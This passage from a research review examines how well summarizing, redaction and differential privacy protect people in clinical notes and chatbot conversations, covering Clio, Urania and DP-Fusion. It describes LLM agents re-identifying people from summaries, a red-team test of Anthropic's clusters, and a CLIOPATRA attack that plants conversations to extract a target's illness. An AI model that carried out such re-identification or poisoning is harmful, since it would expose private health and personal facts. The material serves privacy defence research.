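Voting and reasoning helped, but access to the original judgments helped far more. With that access, the reasoning model's success on direct identifiers such as names rose from 6.6% to 81.5%. Even the general background was fairly generous, since it included court summaries and invented articles about the same cases. Many blanks hold a date or a place, so filling one doesn't necessarily identify a person. Lermen and colleagues mention earlier work in which the best models struggled to name people in anonymized court rulings but did well on Wikipedia articles.

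### Why Ford and colleagues judge the risk very low

Ford and colleagues conclude that the risk from clinical notes is "very low" once a hospital has de-identified them and stored them in a secure data environment. Their risk formula assumes this kind of locked research database, where researchers cannot bring in other data without permission and the custodian can audit what they do and check results before release.

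Ford and colleagues support this with a record of past attacks. A 2011 review found only six publicised attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Only one of the six was on data that had been de-identified to a recognised standard, and it identified 0.013% of the people. Ford and colleagues also know of no patient who has been identified from the MIMIC-III hospital notes or from health data shared in the UK.

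The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than the 0.013% figure, because someone who recognises a neighbour in a database has little reason to announce it, and the neighbour may never find out. The review also predates language models by many years, and most of the attacks it covers were demonstrations by researchers.

The disagreement with the newer studies is smaller than it looks, because they tested different attackers on different people:

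| Test | Whose records | What the attacker could use | Correctly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and Li, invented interviews | People who describe themselves online | The web | 47–48%, best models |
| Washington State | Patients named in the news | News reports | 43% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists who discussed past research | The web | 27% |
| Morris and colleagues | Heart failure patients, most revealing notes | The hospital's patient table | 9% |
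| Wen and Li, real interviews | Professionals in general | The web | 3.4% |
| Attack cited by Ford and colleagues | People in health data de-identified to a standard | Outside records | 0.013% |

A secure environment blocks most of these attacks, because a researcher inside it cannot search the web or import a list of names. But if a hospital installs an open-weight model there to analyse notes, the model's training becomes a source of outside knowledge, which Ford and colleagues do not discuss. Kimi K3 and two similar models could identify 15% to 28% of the AgentDoxx speakers from what they had learned in training. Few patients are as well documented online as those speakers, but patients who are politicians or journalists may be.

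This reassurance does not apply to text released outside the organization that holds it. Regulators who want documents published have to accept some risk, and the recommended limit for drug trial reports, a 0.09 probability of re-identification, is hundreds of times the rate in the attack that Ford and colleagues cite.

### Is a summary safer than a redacted original?

A direct test would give the same attacker a redacted record and a summary of it, and compare how often the attacker identified the right person from each. None of the studies above did this, but several provide indirect evidence.

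The best argument for summaries is that they contain fewer details. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' comments in a general film forum with their comments in more specialised ones. When the attack was set so that 90% of its matches were correct, it identified 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A summary that keeps two facts about a patient should be safer than a note that keeps 20, provided neither fact is very unusual.

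Summarizing offers little protection by itself, though. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues had a model summarize the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then removed names, account names and personal web addresses. An agent with web search identified 226 of the users (67%) from these summaries and gave a wrong name for 25. The same method identified only nine of 36 Reddit users who had asked for career advice, probably because many discussed software jobs in general terms without mentioning an employer or a project.

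The model drew these summaries from long histories of posts and included each person's career, interests and background. The researchers had also left in employers and universities. The users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they may have been less careful than people who want to stay anonymous. The 67% figure is therefore much too high an estimate for careful medical summaries. The result does show that an agent can identify someone from a summary as well as from the original text, if the summary keeps the identifying facts.

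Rewording a redacted note protects against a simple attack in which someone with access to the original files searches them for a phrase copied from the note. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and found that 93% of the eight-word phrases occurred in only one judgment. About 60% of the phrases that gave away the source survived when they asked a small model to reword redacted judgments, but almost none survived when they told it exactly which phrases to change.

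But the rewritten text still meant the same thing. When Lison and Anderson used embeddings to compare it by meaning with every judgment in the collection, the original was nearly always the closest match. In a separate trial, they blacked out more and more words, and the original remained easy to find until about half were gone. A short summary drops more than half of the words, but it drops the least important ones, so it may stay closer to its source than a text with random gaps. The attack requires the full originals, which the hospital's own staff may have but a stranger almost certainly does not.

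Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) showed in *De-identification is not enough* that someone with just one patient's note can often tell whether it was among the de-identified notes used to train a diagnosis-coding model. The note's inclusion could itself be sensitive information.

An agent could start searching for Keller from her job and her island, whether it had the redacted note or the summary. Deleting those two details from the redacted note would therefore protect her better than summarizing the note and leaving them in.

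## Does summarizing many people at once prevent leaks?

Often nobody needs a summary of Maria Keller in particular. Suppose a hospital has a model summarize the notes of 400 patients with leg pain, and the model writes: "Many patients run small businesses and worry about who will look after them during treatment." Keller's note contributed to that sentence, but the sentence would read the same without her note, so the nurse at her practice learns almost nothing about her from it.

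However, the model could just as easily add that one patient, the only vet on her island, is selling her practice. Razeghi (2026), in *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, points out that a single unusual record can affect how a system groups records, names the groups and picks examples. So publishing only group summaries doesn't by itself limit what they reveal about one person.

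Much of the recent work on this problem concerns conversations with AI assistants, which can be as private as medical notes.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use its assistant Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe five main stages:

1. A small model reads each conversation and writes a short description of it, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
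2. A program converts the descriptions into embeddings and sorts similar ones into groups, called clusters.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well because one person may have had 50 conversations about the same illness.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private information.
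5. Another model, the auditor, rates each cluster summary for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

The auditor's scale runs from 1, for text that could single out a person or a small group, to 5, for text with no identifying details. A passing score of 3 means the text might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Private information includes anything that identifies a village of 100 people or a business of 15, so a summary that pointed to Keller's practice should fail even if it didn't name her.

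The whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse of Claude. In that work it skips the minimum sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to individual accounts.

### What leaked at each stage

Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on the text from three points in the process, using a sample of 5,000 conversations:

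| Text | Share with private information (score of 1 or 2) |
|---|---|
| Original conversations | about 10% |
| Descriptions of single conversations | about 1.5% |
| Cluster summaries | none found |

Nearly all the cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4. The instruction to leave out private information seems to have caused most of the drop, since the rate had already fallen by 85% before Clio grouped anything.

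These rates are much lower than those Hughes and colleagues found for summaries of single records, but the two studies counted different things as leaks. Hughes and colleagues counted a patient's sex, which Clio's auditor would ignore.

The auditor may also have made mistakes. It was right 98% of the time on 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details. The 1.5% it reported for the descriptions is only approximate, because it is smaller than the auditor's 2% error rate.

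The finding of no leaks in cluster summaries is probably based on a small sample. Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. At that size, 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 clusters, and finding no leaks in 50 summaries is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 6%.

### Letting outsiders see the results

In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies with the system, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The groups were a laboratory at Stanford University, another at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes no AI company had previously let outsiders run public, independent studies on its usage data.

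Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance the user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers received only cluster descriptions and counts. The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved work with serious consequences, such as legal or financial decisions.

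Nobody in the study could read the original conversations, which also made errors hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected this had happened.

According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), its staff read every cluster description before releasing it, and redacted or removed 1.9% of the clusters for Stanford, 3.3% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR. Anthropic says it did this because some descriptions explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards, so these percentages are not leak rates.

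The company also gave the clusters to the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, which looks for weaknesses in AI systems by attacking them. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with more available if they needed it. They did not re-identify anyone.

They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the description kept phrases peculiar to that software. Since many unrelated people used the project, the link identified none of them, but it shows that distinctive wording can survive every stage of the process, including the human review. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially and to change how Claude writes the descriptions.

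The test is encouraging, particularly because Wen and Li found convincing matches for some interviews Anthropic had published individually. But one group's failure over two weeks is limited evidence.

### What counts as a breach

The testers worked from a threat model, a document that sets out which attacks a system should withstand. Anthropic bases its threat model on the EDPB's three criteria and the ICO's motivated intruder. Anthropic assumes that the intruder has the most capable AI models available, knows how the system works, and has seen everything published about the study.

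An attack succeeds if it does any of four things:

- It links an identifiable person to their use of Claude.
- It reveals a sensitive fact about an identifiable person.
- It reveals something about a small, recognizable group, such as a local congregation.
- It reveals an organization's secrets, such as a product it has not announced.

A cluster can threaten privacy even if an attacker can't narrow it to one person. Narrowing it to 20 real people would be a minor concern if the cluster were about swimming, but a serious one if it were about ending a relationship.

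The model excludes facts about large populations, such as that some Claude users are looking for jobs. It also excludes recovering small numbers that Anthropic has suppressed, unless this leads to one of the four harms. For example, if a cluster of 100 conversations shows 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration. The model also leaves out the security of Anthropic's computers and the company's own use of the conversations.

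The intruder in this model works only from published material. *CLIOPATRA*, a paper accepted for NeurIPS 2026, found that an adversary who can add conversations to a local copy of Clio could recover a target's illness from invented medical chats in up to 65% of cases.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the sampling dates only after a study, so an adversary would not know when to act or what the researchers were asking. Claude handles so many conversations that few of those the adversary added would probably end up in the random sample. Any that did would still have to form a large enough cluster and get past automatic and human review.

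The Imperial test can't settle this disagreement, because the testers received finished clusters and couldn't add anything. Anthropic's reply is mostly about how hard it would be to get the conversations into a study. A hospital that summarized messages from the public over a known period could not rely on the same obstacles.

### When a summary quotes its examples

Clio's models describe each cluster in their own words. Some systems instead illustrate a cluster with quotations from it, which is much riskier.

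*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured the risk using 3,000 generated conversations on 24 topics. About 60% of them contained canaries, which were made-up email addresses, phone numbers, street addresses and unusual phrases planted to detect leaks. A program grouped the conversations into 54 clusters, 52 of which contained canaries, and summarized each cluster by quoting representative examples.

Canaries appeared in 50 of the 52 summaries (96%), though only 51 of the 1,835 planted canaries (2.8%) leaked. As with single documents, nearly every summary can leak something even when only a small share of the items leak.

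Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and used pattern matching to delete anything that looked like an identifier. No canaries leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

He did not test the two defences separately, but the minimum size probably contributed little. The 32 remaining clusters still held 1,699 canaries, 93% of the original number, and a quotation exposes its author as much in a cluster of 200 people as in a cluster of five. His minimum also counted conversations rather than people, so all 25 conversations could have come from one user. The pattern matching was easy because the strings had a known form, and it would not have recognised a description such as "the only vet on her small island".

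A safer alternative is to publish keywords. For a cluster about programming, Mehta gives the example "Topics: Python debugging, code errors, learning resources, JSON parsing". This list quotes nobody, but he reports no leak rate for the method. Readers also can't tell from the keywords whether people were asking for help, complaining or comparing products.

Keywords can leak private information if a program takes them from the conversations. Methods that look for distinctive words give more weight to rare ones, so they can pick out a surname that one person repeats many times.

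### Differential privacy

Minimum group sizes, instructions and audits make leaks less likely, but none of them sets a limit on what a reader can learn. Suppose the hospital reports that 41 of its 400 patients have a certain disease. Keller then withdraws her note, and the hospital publishes a new figure of 40 out of 399. Both groups are large, but anyone who knows that she withdrew can work out that she has the disease.

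Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. It requires that any given result be almost equally likely whether or not the collection includes a particular record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A program *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two collections *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs *E*,

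Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + *δ*

Here Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] is the probability that the program's output on *x* falls in *E*. The privacy budget, *ε* (epsilon), limits how much difference one record can make, so a smaller *ε* means more privacy. The number *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

If *δ* is zero and *ε* is 0.1, no result can be more than 1.11 times as likely with Keller's note as without it. The limit rises to 2.7 times if *ε* is 1 and 148 times if *ε* is 5. If a neighbour thinks there is a 10% chance that the collection includes Keller's note, a summary with an *ε* of 1 can raise that estimate to 23% at most.

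The limit holds no matter what the neighbour already knows, which none of Clio's protections can guarantee. But it depends on concealing each record among others, so it doesn't directly apply to a summary of one document.

### How Urania uses it

Urania, developed at Google, starts like Clio, with a model describing each conversation and a program turning the descriptions into embeddings. It then adds noise at three points:

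- **Clustering.** The program adds noise when it calculates the centre of each cluster, so that no conversation has much influence on where the centres lie.
- **Cluster sizes.** It adds noise to the number of conversations in each cluster, then drops clusters that fall below a minimum.
- **Keywords.** A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the count for each keyword and keeps the most common.

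Finally, a model writes the cluster's summary from the keywords alone. It receives no conversations or descriptions, so the guarantee holds even if the model doesn't follow its instructions.

The amount of noise depends on how much one conversation can change a count. Since each conversation can add up to five keywords, the noise at a keyword budget of 1 shifts each count by about five on average. That barely affects the count of a keyword that occurs 200 times, but it obscures the count of one that occurs twice. Noise therefore distorts small clusters more than large ones.

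### What the noise costs

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared its topics with those from a simplified version of Clio that has no formal guarantee. The total *ε* below is the sum of the budgets for the three steps and for building the keyword list.

| Setting | Total *ε* | Topics kept | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% | not given |
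| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | not given |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | about 300 |

Even the "high privacy" setting, which loses 92% of the topics, allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a record as without it. At an *ε* of 17, the limit is about 24 million times, so the formal guarantee provides very little protection.

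The losses are also uneven. From the loosest privacy setting to the next loosest, the number of clusters fell by 11%, but the share of topics kept fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering drops whole kinds of conversation. With tighter privacy budgets, many cluster centres are far from any real data, and some have no conversations assigned to them.

The surviving summaries can be vague or wrong. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The version without noise put it under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because the word "Russian" was not on the keyword list.

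A language model that compared pairs of summaries nevertheless chose Urania's summary over the other 62% to 70% of the time. But both kinds scored poorly when a model rated the summaries separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether one sensitive conversation was among 100. Their detector scored 0.58 against the version without noise and 0.53 against Urania, where guessing would score 0.5. The detector was too weak to show much about either system.

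Another Google team, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), measured in *SHIP* how much an analyst could learn from Urania's output. They had an AI agent answer questions about a collection of real chatbot conversations using only what Urania or their own system, SHIP, released. With an *ε* of 1, the agent answered 6% of the questions correctly using Urania's summaries and 63% using SHIP's output. Raising *ε* to 10 lifted Urania's score only to 7%, so noise was not its main problem.

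SHIP sorts each record into categories, such as the task and the topic, and releases an invented table with roughly the same statistics. The table preserves connections between categories that a cluster summary loses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test suits SHIP because it receives the analysts' questions in advance. Urania, by contrast, is meant for exploring a collection when nobody knows what to ask.

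### A much smaller budget

Google has since used Urania on real conversations with a far stricter guarantee. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, studied 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. The total *ε* was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make any result at most 4% more likely. After they dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, they still had about 800 clusters, with titles as specific as "Playful Baldness Transformations in Image Editing".

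Random sampling probably explains much of the difference from the earlier test. If a program includes each conversation with probability *q*, its overall budget is

*ε*(overall) = ln(1 + *q*(e^*ε* − 1))

where *ε* is the budget for analysing the sample. If Google sampled one conversation in 100, it could have spent an *ε* of 1.6 on the analysis and still had an overall *ε* of 0.04. The clusters were also large, at roughly 2,500 conversations each on average, so noise mattered less.

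The noise still prevented Tucker-Ray and colleagues from precisely comparing the language people used for different purposes. They also don't report how many topics the method missed, so the study doesn't show that Urania has solved the problem of lost topics.

A hospital with 400 notes has neither millions of records nor a large pool to sample from, so it would have to accept a weak guarantee or very general summaries. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy consultant who writes the blog *Ted is writing things*, argues that organizations may not always need differential privacy but should explain why if they don't use it. He suggests that Clio may not need it, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has now published the clusters from its pilot, so that reason no longer applies to those clusters.

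### One conversation or one person

Urania's guarantee covers a single conversation, but people usually have many. The *ε* values add up, so for a user with 50 conversations in the collection, an *ε* of 0.04 becomes 2, and a result can be up to 7.4 times as likely with that user as without them. A hospital that protected each note separately would have the same problem, since a patient like Keller may have dozens.

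Razeghi proposes a system, DP-SPIN, that adds up everything one user contributes and caps the total before adding noise. The privacy guarantee then covers each person, however many records they have. A program also checks the summary against the noisy figures, because a summary can protect everyone's privacy and still describe a rare complaint as the most common one.

The drawback is that someone has to settle the list of topics before the system looks at the records. If "selling a business" is not on the list, the summary can't mention it, even if half the patients are selling one.

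## Where does summarizing conflict with protecting?

Many of the leaks described so far are plain mistakes. GPT-5 left the Royal Darwin Hospital's name in a letterhead, and DeepSeek removed a name but then included it in a list of its removals. In both cases, a different text would have leaked less and been just as useful, and a better model would probably have written it.

Sometimes the information a reader needs reveals what the hospital wants to protect, so no summary can provide one without leaking the other. Even a more capable model can only help the hospital choose between a less useful summary and a less private one.

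### Conflicts that no model can remove

The simplest conflict arises when the protected fact is the main point of the document. Suppose a manager asks for a summary of a resignation letter that leaves out why the employee resigned, and the letter is about little else. An honest summary would contain little more than "She is leaving on 1 June." The same can happen with pictures. Bissias and colleagues found that hiding a celebrity's identity in photographs can be easier than hiding which fast food chain a set of photographs shows, perhaps because branding covers so much of a restaurant.

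In other cases the model can leave out the protected fact, but the reader needs other information that implies it. US hospitals have to remove references to HIV before they send a patient's records to, say, an insurer handling an accident claim. *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees* (Sánchez and Batet, 2017) points out that these references include drugs, treatments and symptoms from which a reader could infer the infection. But a pharmacist checking a new prescription against the patient's other drugs needs to see the HIV drugs, and will know what they are for.

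Several ordinary facts can also identify someone when combined, as Maria Keller's age, job and island do. Deleting one of them may be enough to protect her, so a model has some choice about which to leave out, unless the reader needs them all.

An omission can also reveal information. Sánchez and Batet (2014), in *C-sanitized*, note that blacked-out passages can alert a reader that a document is sensitive. A summary doesn't mark what it leaves out, but someone who reads many summaries from one clinic may notice what is missing. If the clinic's summaries normally include "HIV negative", and the model omits the result only when it is positive, the omission reveals the positive result. The clinic can prevent this by omitting the result from every summary, but then doctors also lose the negative results, which didn't need protecting.

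Two summaries can also reveal something together that neither reveals alone. Suppose the hospital sends a disease registry a summary with Keller's diagnosis, her age and the week of her admission. It sends a charity for rural vets one with her job, her island, her age and the same week. Neither recipient can connect the vet with the disease, but anyone who obtains both summaries can match the age and the week and learn the diagnosis of the island's only vet. A model writing the second summary can't prevent this unless it has access to the first, and even then it may have to leave out something the charity needs.

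Someone who holds the original files can match a summary to its source by meaning. Lison and Anderson consider it generally infeasible to prevent this without badly distorting the text.

### How much must a useful summary reveal?

Information theory sets a minimum. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let *S* be the summary, *T* the message that its reader needs, and *P* the protected fact. Then

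*I*(*S*;*P*) ≥ *I*(*S*;*T*) − *H*(*T*|*P*)

- *I*(*S*;*P*) is the number of bits that a reader learns about the protected fact from the summary, on average. This is the leak.
- *I*(*S*;*T*) is the number of bits that the reader learns about the message, which measures how useful the summary is.
- *H*(*T*|*P*) is how uncertain the message would still be to someone who already knew the protected fact. It is zero if the protected fact settles the message, and largest if the two are unrelated.

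The proof takes two lines:

*I*(*S*;*T*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*T*,*P*) = *I*(*S*;*P*) + *I*(*S*;*T*|*P*)

*I*(*S*;*T*|*P*) ≤ *H*(*T*|*P*)

The summary must contain at least as much information about the message and the protected fact together as about the message alone. This joint information is the sum of what the summary reveals about the protected fact and what it adds about the message once that fact is known. The second amount cannot exceed the uncertainty about the message that remains at that point. So what the summary reveals about the protected fact must be at least its information about the message minus that remaining uncertainty.

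Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely diagnoses, and the hospital protects the diagnosis. Identifying it takes 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions can narrow eight possibilities to one. A pharmacist needs to know which drug the patient takes. The hospital uses four drugs, each for two of the diagnoses, so identifying the drug takes 2 bits. Anyone who knows the diagnosis knows the drug, so *H*(*T*|*P*) is zero. However it is worded, a summary that names the drug therefore leaks at least 2 − 0 = 2 bits about the diagnosis, which narrows the eight possibilities to two.

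The hospital can reduce the leak by telling the pharmacist less. If the four drugs fall into two classes, a summary that names only the class conveys 1 bit and leaves four possible diagnoses. A receptionist might need to know only which of two weeks the patient will come in. If the week is unrelated to the illness, *I*(*S*;*T*) and *H*(*T*|*P*) are both 1, so the bound is zero and a summary can be fully useful without leaking anything.

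Partial leaks also add up. A summary that narrows the eight possible diagnoses to four leaks 1 bit. Three such summaries together reveal the diagnosis if each one halves the remaining possibilities.

The bound is an average, so it can hide a serious leak. Suppose seven of the diagnoses share one drug and the eighth has its own. Naming the drug then leaks only about 0.54 bits on average, but for the one patient in eight who takes the other drug, it reveals the exact diagnosis. The bound is also only a minimum, and a carelessly written summary can leak much more.

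### How large a crowd does Keller need?

When ordinary facts identify somebody jointly, the hospital can count how many people fit them. Suppose that a summary leaves out Keller's job and her island but keeps her diagnosis, her region and her age band. The country has 60 million people, the disease affects one person in a million, the region holds 5% of the population, and the age band holds one eighth. These figures are only illustrative. The expected number of people who fit is

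60,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.05 × 1/8 = 0.375

or about 0.4. Keller exists, so this is best read as the expected number of other people who fit. There is a 69% chance that nobody else does.

The calculation assumes that the three facts are independent, so that the disease is equally common in every region and age band. If half of all patients were in Keller's age band, the expected number would be 1.5 instead of 0.4. If the summary also revealed her sex, the expected number would fall by about half.

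A more general description fits more people, which makes the person harder to identify, but each generalization also leaves the reader with less information. The table is based on the assumptions that half the population is over 40 and that one person in 20,000 has some rare blood cancer, the broader category that includes Keller's disease.

| What the summary keeps | Expected number of people | What the reader loses |
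|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, region, age band | 0.4 | Nothing |
| Diagnosis, region | 3 | Her age |
| Diagnosis, age band | 7.5 | Where the case occurred |
| Diagnosis, "over 40" | 30 | Where it occurred, and her exact age band |
| "A rare blood cancer", region, age band | 19 | The disease, and so most of the medical interest |

Regulators recommend a limit of 0.09 for drug trial reports, which corresponds to a crowd of about 11 people. Only the last two rows meet it. The fourth row is clearly better for a doctor who wants to learn about the disease, but a health authority counting blood cancers in each region would prefer the fifth.

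None of these crowds protects Keller if the summary adds that she is the only vet on her island. A crowd also hides only who someone is, a weakness Sánchez and Batet describe in *k*-anonymity, which relies on such crowds. If everyone in the group has the same illness, an attacker who knows Keller is in the group learns her illness without working out which record is hers.

### What has protection cost in practice?

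Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, measured how de-identification affected GPT-4's ability to find housing problems in 539 notes about pregnant patients at Providence, a US hospital group. They gave GPT-4 the original notes, a fully de-identified version, and a version de-identified except for the real dates.

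| Notes | Recall, current housing problems | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 83.1% |
| De-identified, real dates kept | 83.4% | 84.9% |
| Fully de-identified | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The researchers had labelled 223 of the notes as describing a current problem, and GPT-4 found about 21 fewer of these after full de-identification. Keeping the dates reduced that loss by about five notes. Recall for any mention of housing fell from 78% to 70%. Ralevski and colleagues attributed the small rise in precision to GPT-4 giving slightly different answers each time, which may also explain a little of the fall in recall.

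Part of this loss was avoidable. The software had replaced some towns and counties with medical facilities and, in one case, a jail, so patients with a home sometimes seemed not to have one. Using another town's name would have hidden the place just as well. In other notes, the altered dates made a past housing problem look current. A model newer than GPT-4, which is now obsolete, might be less easily misled by an odd replacement, but it could not recover information that is no longer in the note.

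Software can avoid some of the trouble with dates by shifting every date in a record by the same amount, as the organisers of the 2006 contest did. But this still hides the season, and *Automatic de-identification of textual documents in the electronic health record*, a 2010 review, notes that some diseases follow seasonal patterns. The review also lists places, occupations and ages above 89 as potentially valuable information that de-identification removes.

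Researchers sometimes accept the risk of keeping a detail because their study needs it. Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data*, kept calendar dates in patient notes because they needed the timing of events to study cancer treatment at two Japanese hospitals. Their system first masks every character of a note, then restores the dates, medical terms it recognises and words from a list of safe expressions. In the major cancer groups, a median of 9.9% to 15% of the characters stayed masked. People who checked 400 of the released notes found no apparent direct identifiers, a result compatible with up to about 0.75% of notes containing one.

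Those percentages do not measure how much medical information the notes lost. For example, phrases such as "not found" usually stay masked. They are short, but a negative result can matter as much as a positive one. The data the system extracts also omits findings that a doctor ruled out. Because the system replaces each character with one asterisk, a reader can still see how long a hidden name is.

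Meldau and colleagues used a more informative method to check their redacted reports of suspected side effects. An expert read the reports in which the model had blacked out words that were not names and judged whether any clinical information seemed to be missing. The expert then saw the hidden words and judged again. The second judgment reveals losses that a reader of the redacted text would not suspect.

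### The cost depends on the task

In *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (September 2026), Liu, Xie and colleagues examined how removing private details from requests to a chatbot affects the quality of its answers. They took 384 requests, each with five private statements, and deleted one statement at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each request with and without the statement, and another model scored the answers for quality.

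In requests to carry out a specific task, deleting a statement about the user's relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points on average. Deleting a statement about the user's health raised the score by 0.19 points in those requests but lowered it by 5.78 in personal conversations. Deleting financial details from requests for information raised the score by 0.56 points.

The points have no natural unit, and the 1,920 statements are spread over up to 42 combinations of request and detail, so gains as small as 0.19 may well be noise. The large differences are more convincing and suggest that no fixed list of harmless deletions suits every purpose.

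The researchers also compared deleting details with replacing them with invented ones. For health details in specific tasks, deletion was better by 14.04 points, because the chatbot based its answers on the invented details. The misplaced jail caused a similar problem for GPT-4. In personal conversations, replacing health details was slightly better, by 1.64 points, because the chatbot could still respond with sympathy.

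Some details also made others redundant. If a user mentions being a student, deleting the statement that they study a lot changes the answer little. Liu and colleagues conclude that removing a detail may not protect it when another detail implies it. They infer this from the quality of the answers and did not test whether a reader could recover the deleted detail, but their conclusion fits the case of the HIV drugs.

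These results led to a small model trained to delete, replace or keep each detail according to what the user wants. Even in the mode that puts privacy first, 40.5% of the private statements remained in the requests. The model also puts private details back into the chatbot's answer. That works when the user is the only reader, but a summary for somebody else has to leave those details out.

### Guarantees for a single document

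Since ordinary differential privacy does not directly cover a summary of one document, researchers have proposed other guarantees for that case.

Sánchez and Batet let the hospital set in words the limit on what a text may reveal. In their first model, C-sanitization, a text passes if nothing in it reveals a protected fact with certainty, given what an attacker is assumed to know. Such a text can still reveal too much, since it may hide AIDS but show that the patient has a disorder of the immune system. The later version therefore adds a more general term as the limit. If the protected fact is "AIDS" and the limit is "chronic disorder", the text may reveal no more about AIDS than the words "chronic disorder" would.

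To apply this, a program needs to measure how strongly a term *t* points to a protected fact *c*. It uses pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*c*;*t*) = log₂ [*p*(*c*,*t*) / (*p*(*c*) × *p*(*t*))]

where *p*(*c*,*t*) is how often the two occur together. A term fails if its PMI is above −log₂ *p*(*g*), where *g* is the general term that sets the limit. The program then replaces it with something vaguer.

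Unlike the average in the information bound, this test catches the patient with the special drug. That drug and its diagnosis each occur in one case in eight, always together, so their PMI is log₂ [(1/8) / (1/8 × 1/8)] = 3 bits, which is enough to identify the diagnosis. The drug shared by the other seven diagnoses has a PMI of only 0.19 bits with each of them. If the limit is 1 bit, the amount revealed by naming a category that covers half the diagnoses, the special drug fails and the shared one passes.

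Sánchez and Batet tried the method on the Wikipedia articles about HIV and sexually transmitted diseases, and compared its choices with those of a human expert. When the program checked terms one at a time, it found 77% of the terms the expert had removed, with 77% precision, in about two minutes per article. When it also checked pairs, it found all the terms the expert had removed, but precision fell to 62%, so more than a third of what it removed was material the expert would have kept. The time also rose to 41 minutes. The test was very small, with two articles and one expert.

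The guarantee depends on how accurately the program estimates what the attacker knows. Sánchez and Batet estimate this by counting the web pages where terms appear together, which is reasonable for drugs and diseases. But no web page connects a mainland vet's visit with the sale of Keller's practice, so the program would rate the visit as safe to mention.

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, instead adapt differential privacy to single documents by protecting groups of words. Somebody first tags the sensitive words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. A language model then rewrites the document one token at a time:

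1. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from a version of the document without any sensitive words.
2. It repeats the calculation for each group, with only that group's words put back.
3. A program blends each group's probabilities with those from the redacted version. It gives the group as much weight as it can without moving the result further from the redacted version than a preset limit allows.
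4. The program averages the blends and draws the next token.

Adding or removing a given group of words in the document changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^*ε*, apart from a small allowance. This holds even if the attacker knows the method, the model and the rest of the document.

The researchers tested this on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The attacker had to pick the true hidden words from five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the original text, and a perfect prediction would score 1.

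| What the model paraphrased | Perplexity | Attacker correct |
|---|---|---|
| The original, with a request to ensure privacy | 1.03 | 63% |
| A version without the sensitive words | 1.46 | 28% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29% |

The result in the first row is a reason not to rely on a privacy instruction. DP-Fusion did far better, but about the same as deleting the sensitive words before paraphrasing. When a judging model compared how much information the paraphrases kept, it chose DP-Fusion's over those made from the redacted version 45% of the time at the strictest setting and 56% at the loosest. Thareja and colleagues expect larger gains in documents with more sensitive words, and report seeing them on a set of medical texts.

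The formal guarantee was weak. The values of *ε* ran from 16 to 66, and even at 16 an output can be about nine million times as likely with a group as without it. The values are high partly because of the accounting. With the researchers' settings, the formula cannot give an *ε* below 6.9, even if no sensitive information gets through. The attack results are therefore better evidence of privacy than *ε* is. The method also takes more computation, because a document with eight groups needs nine calculations for every token.

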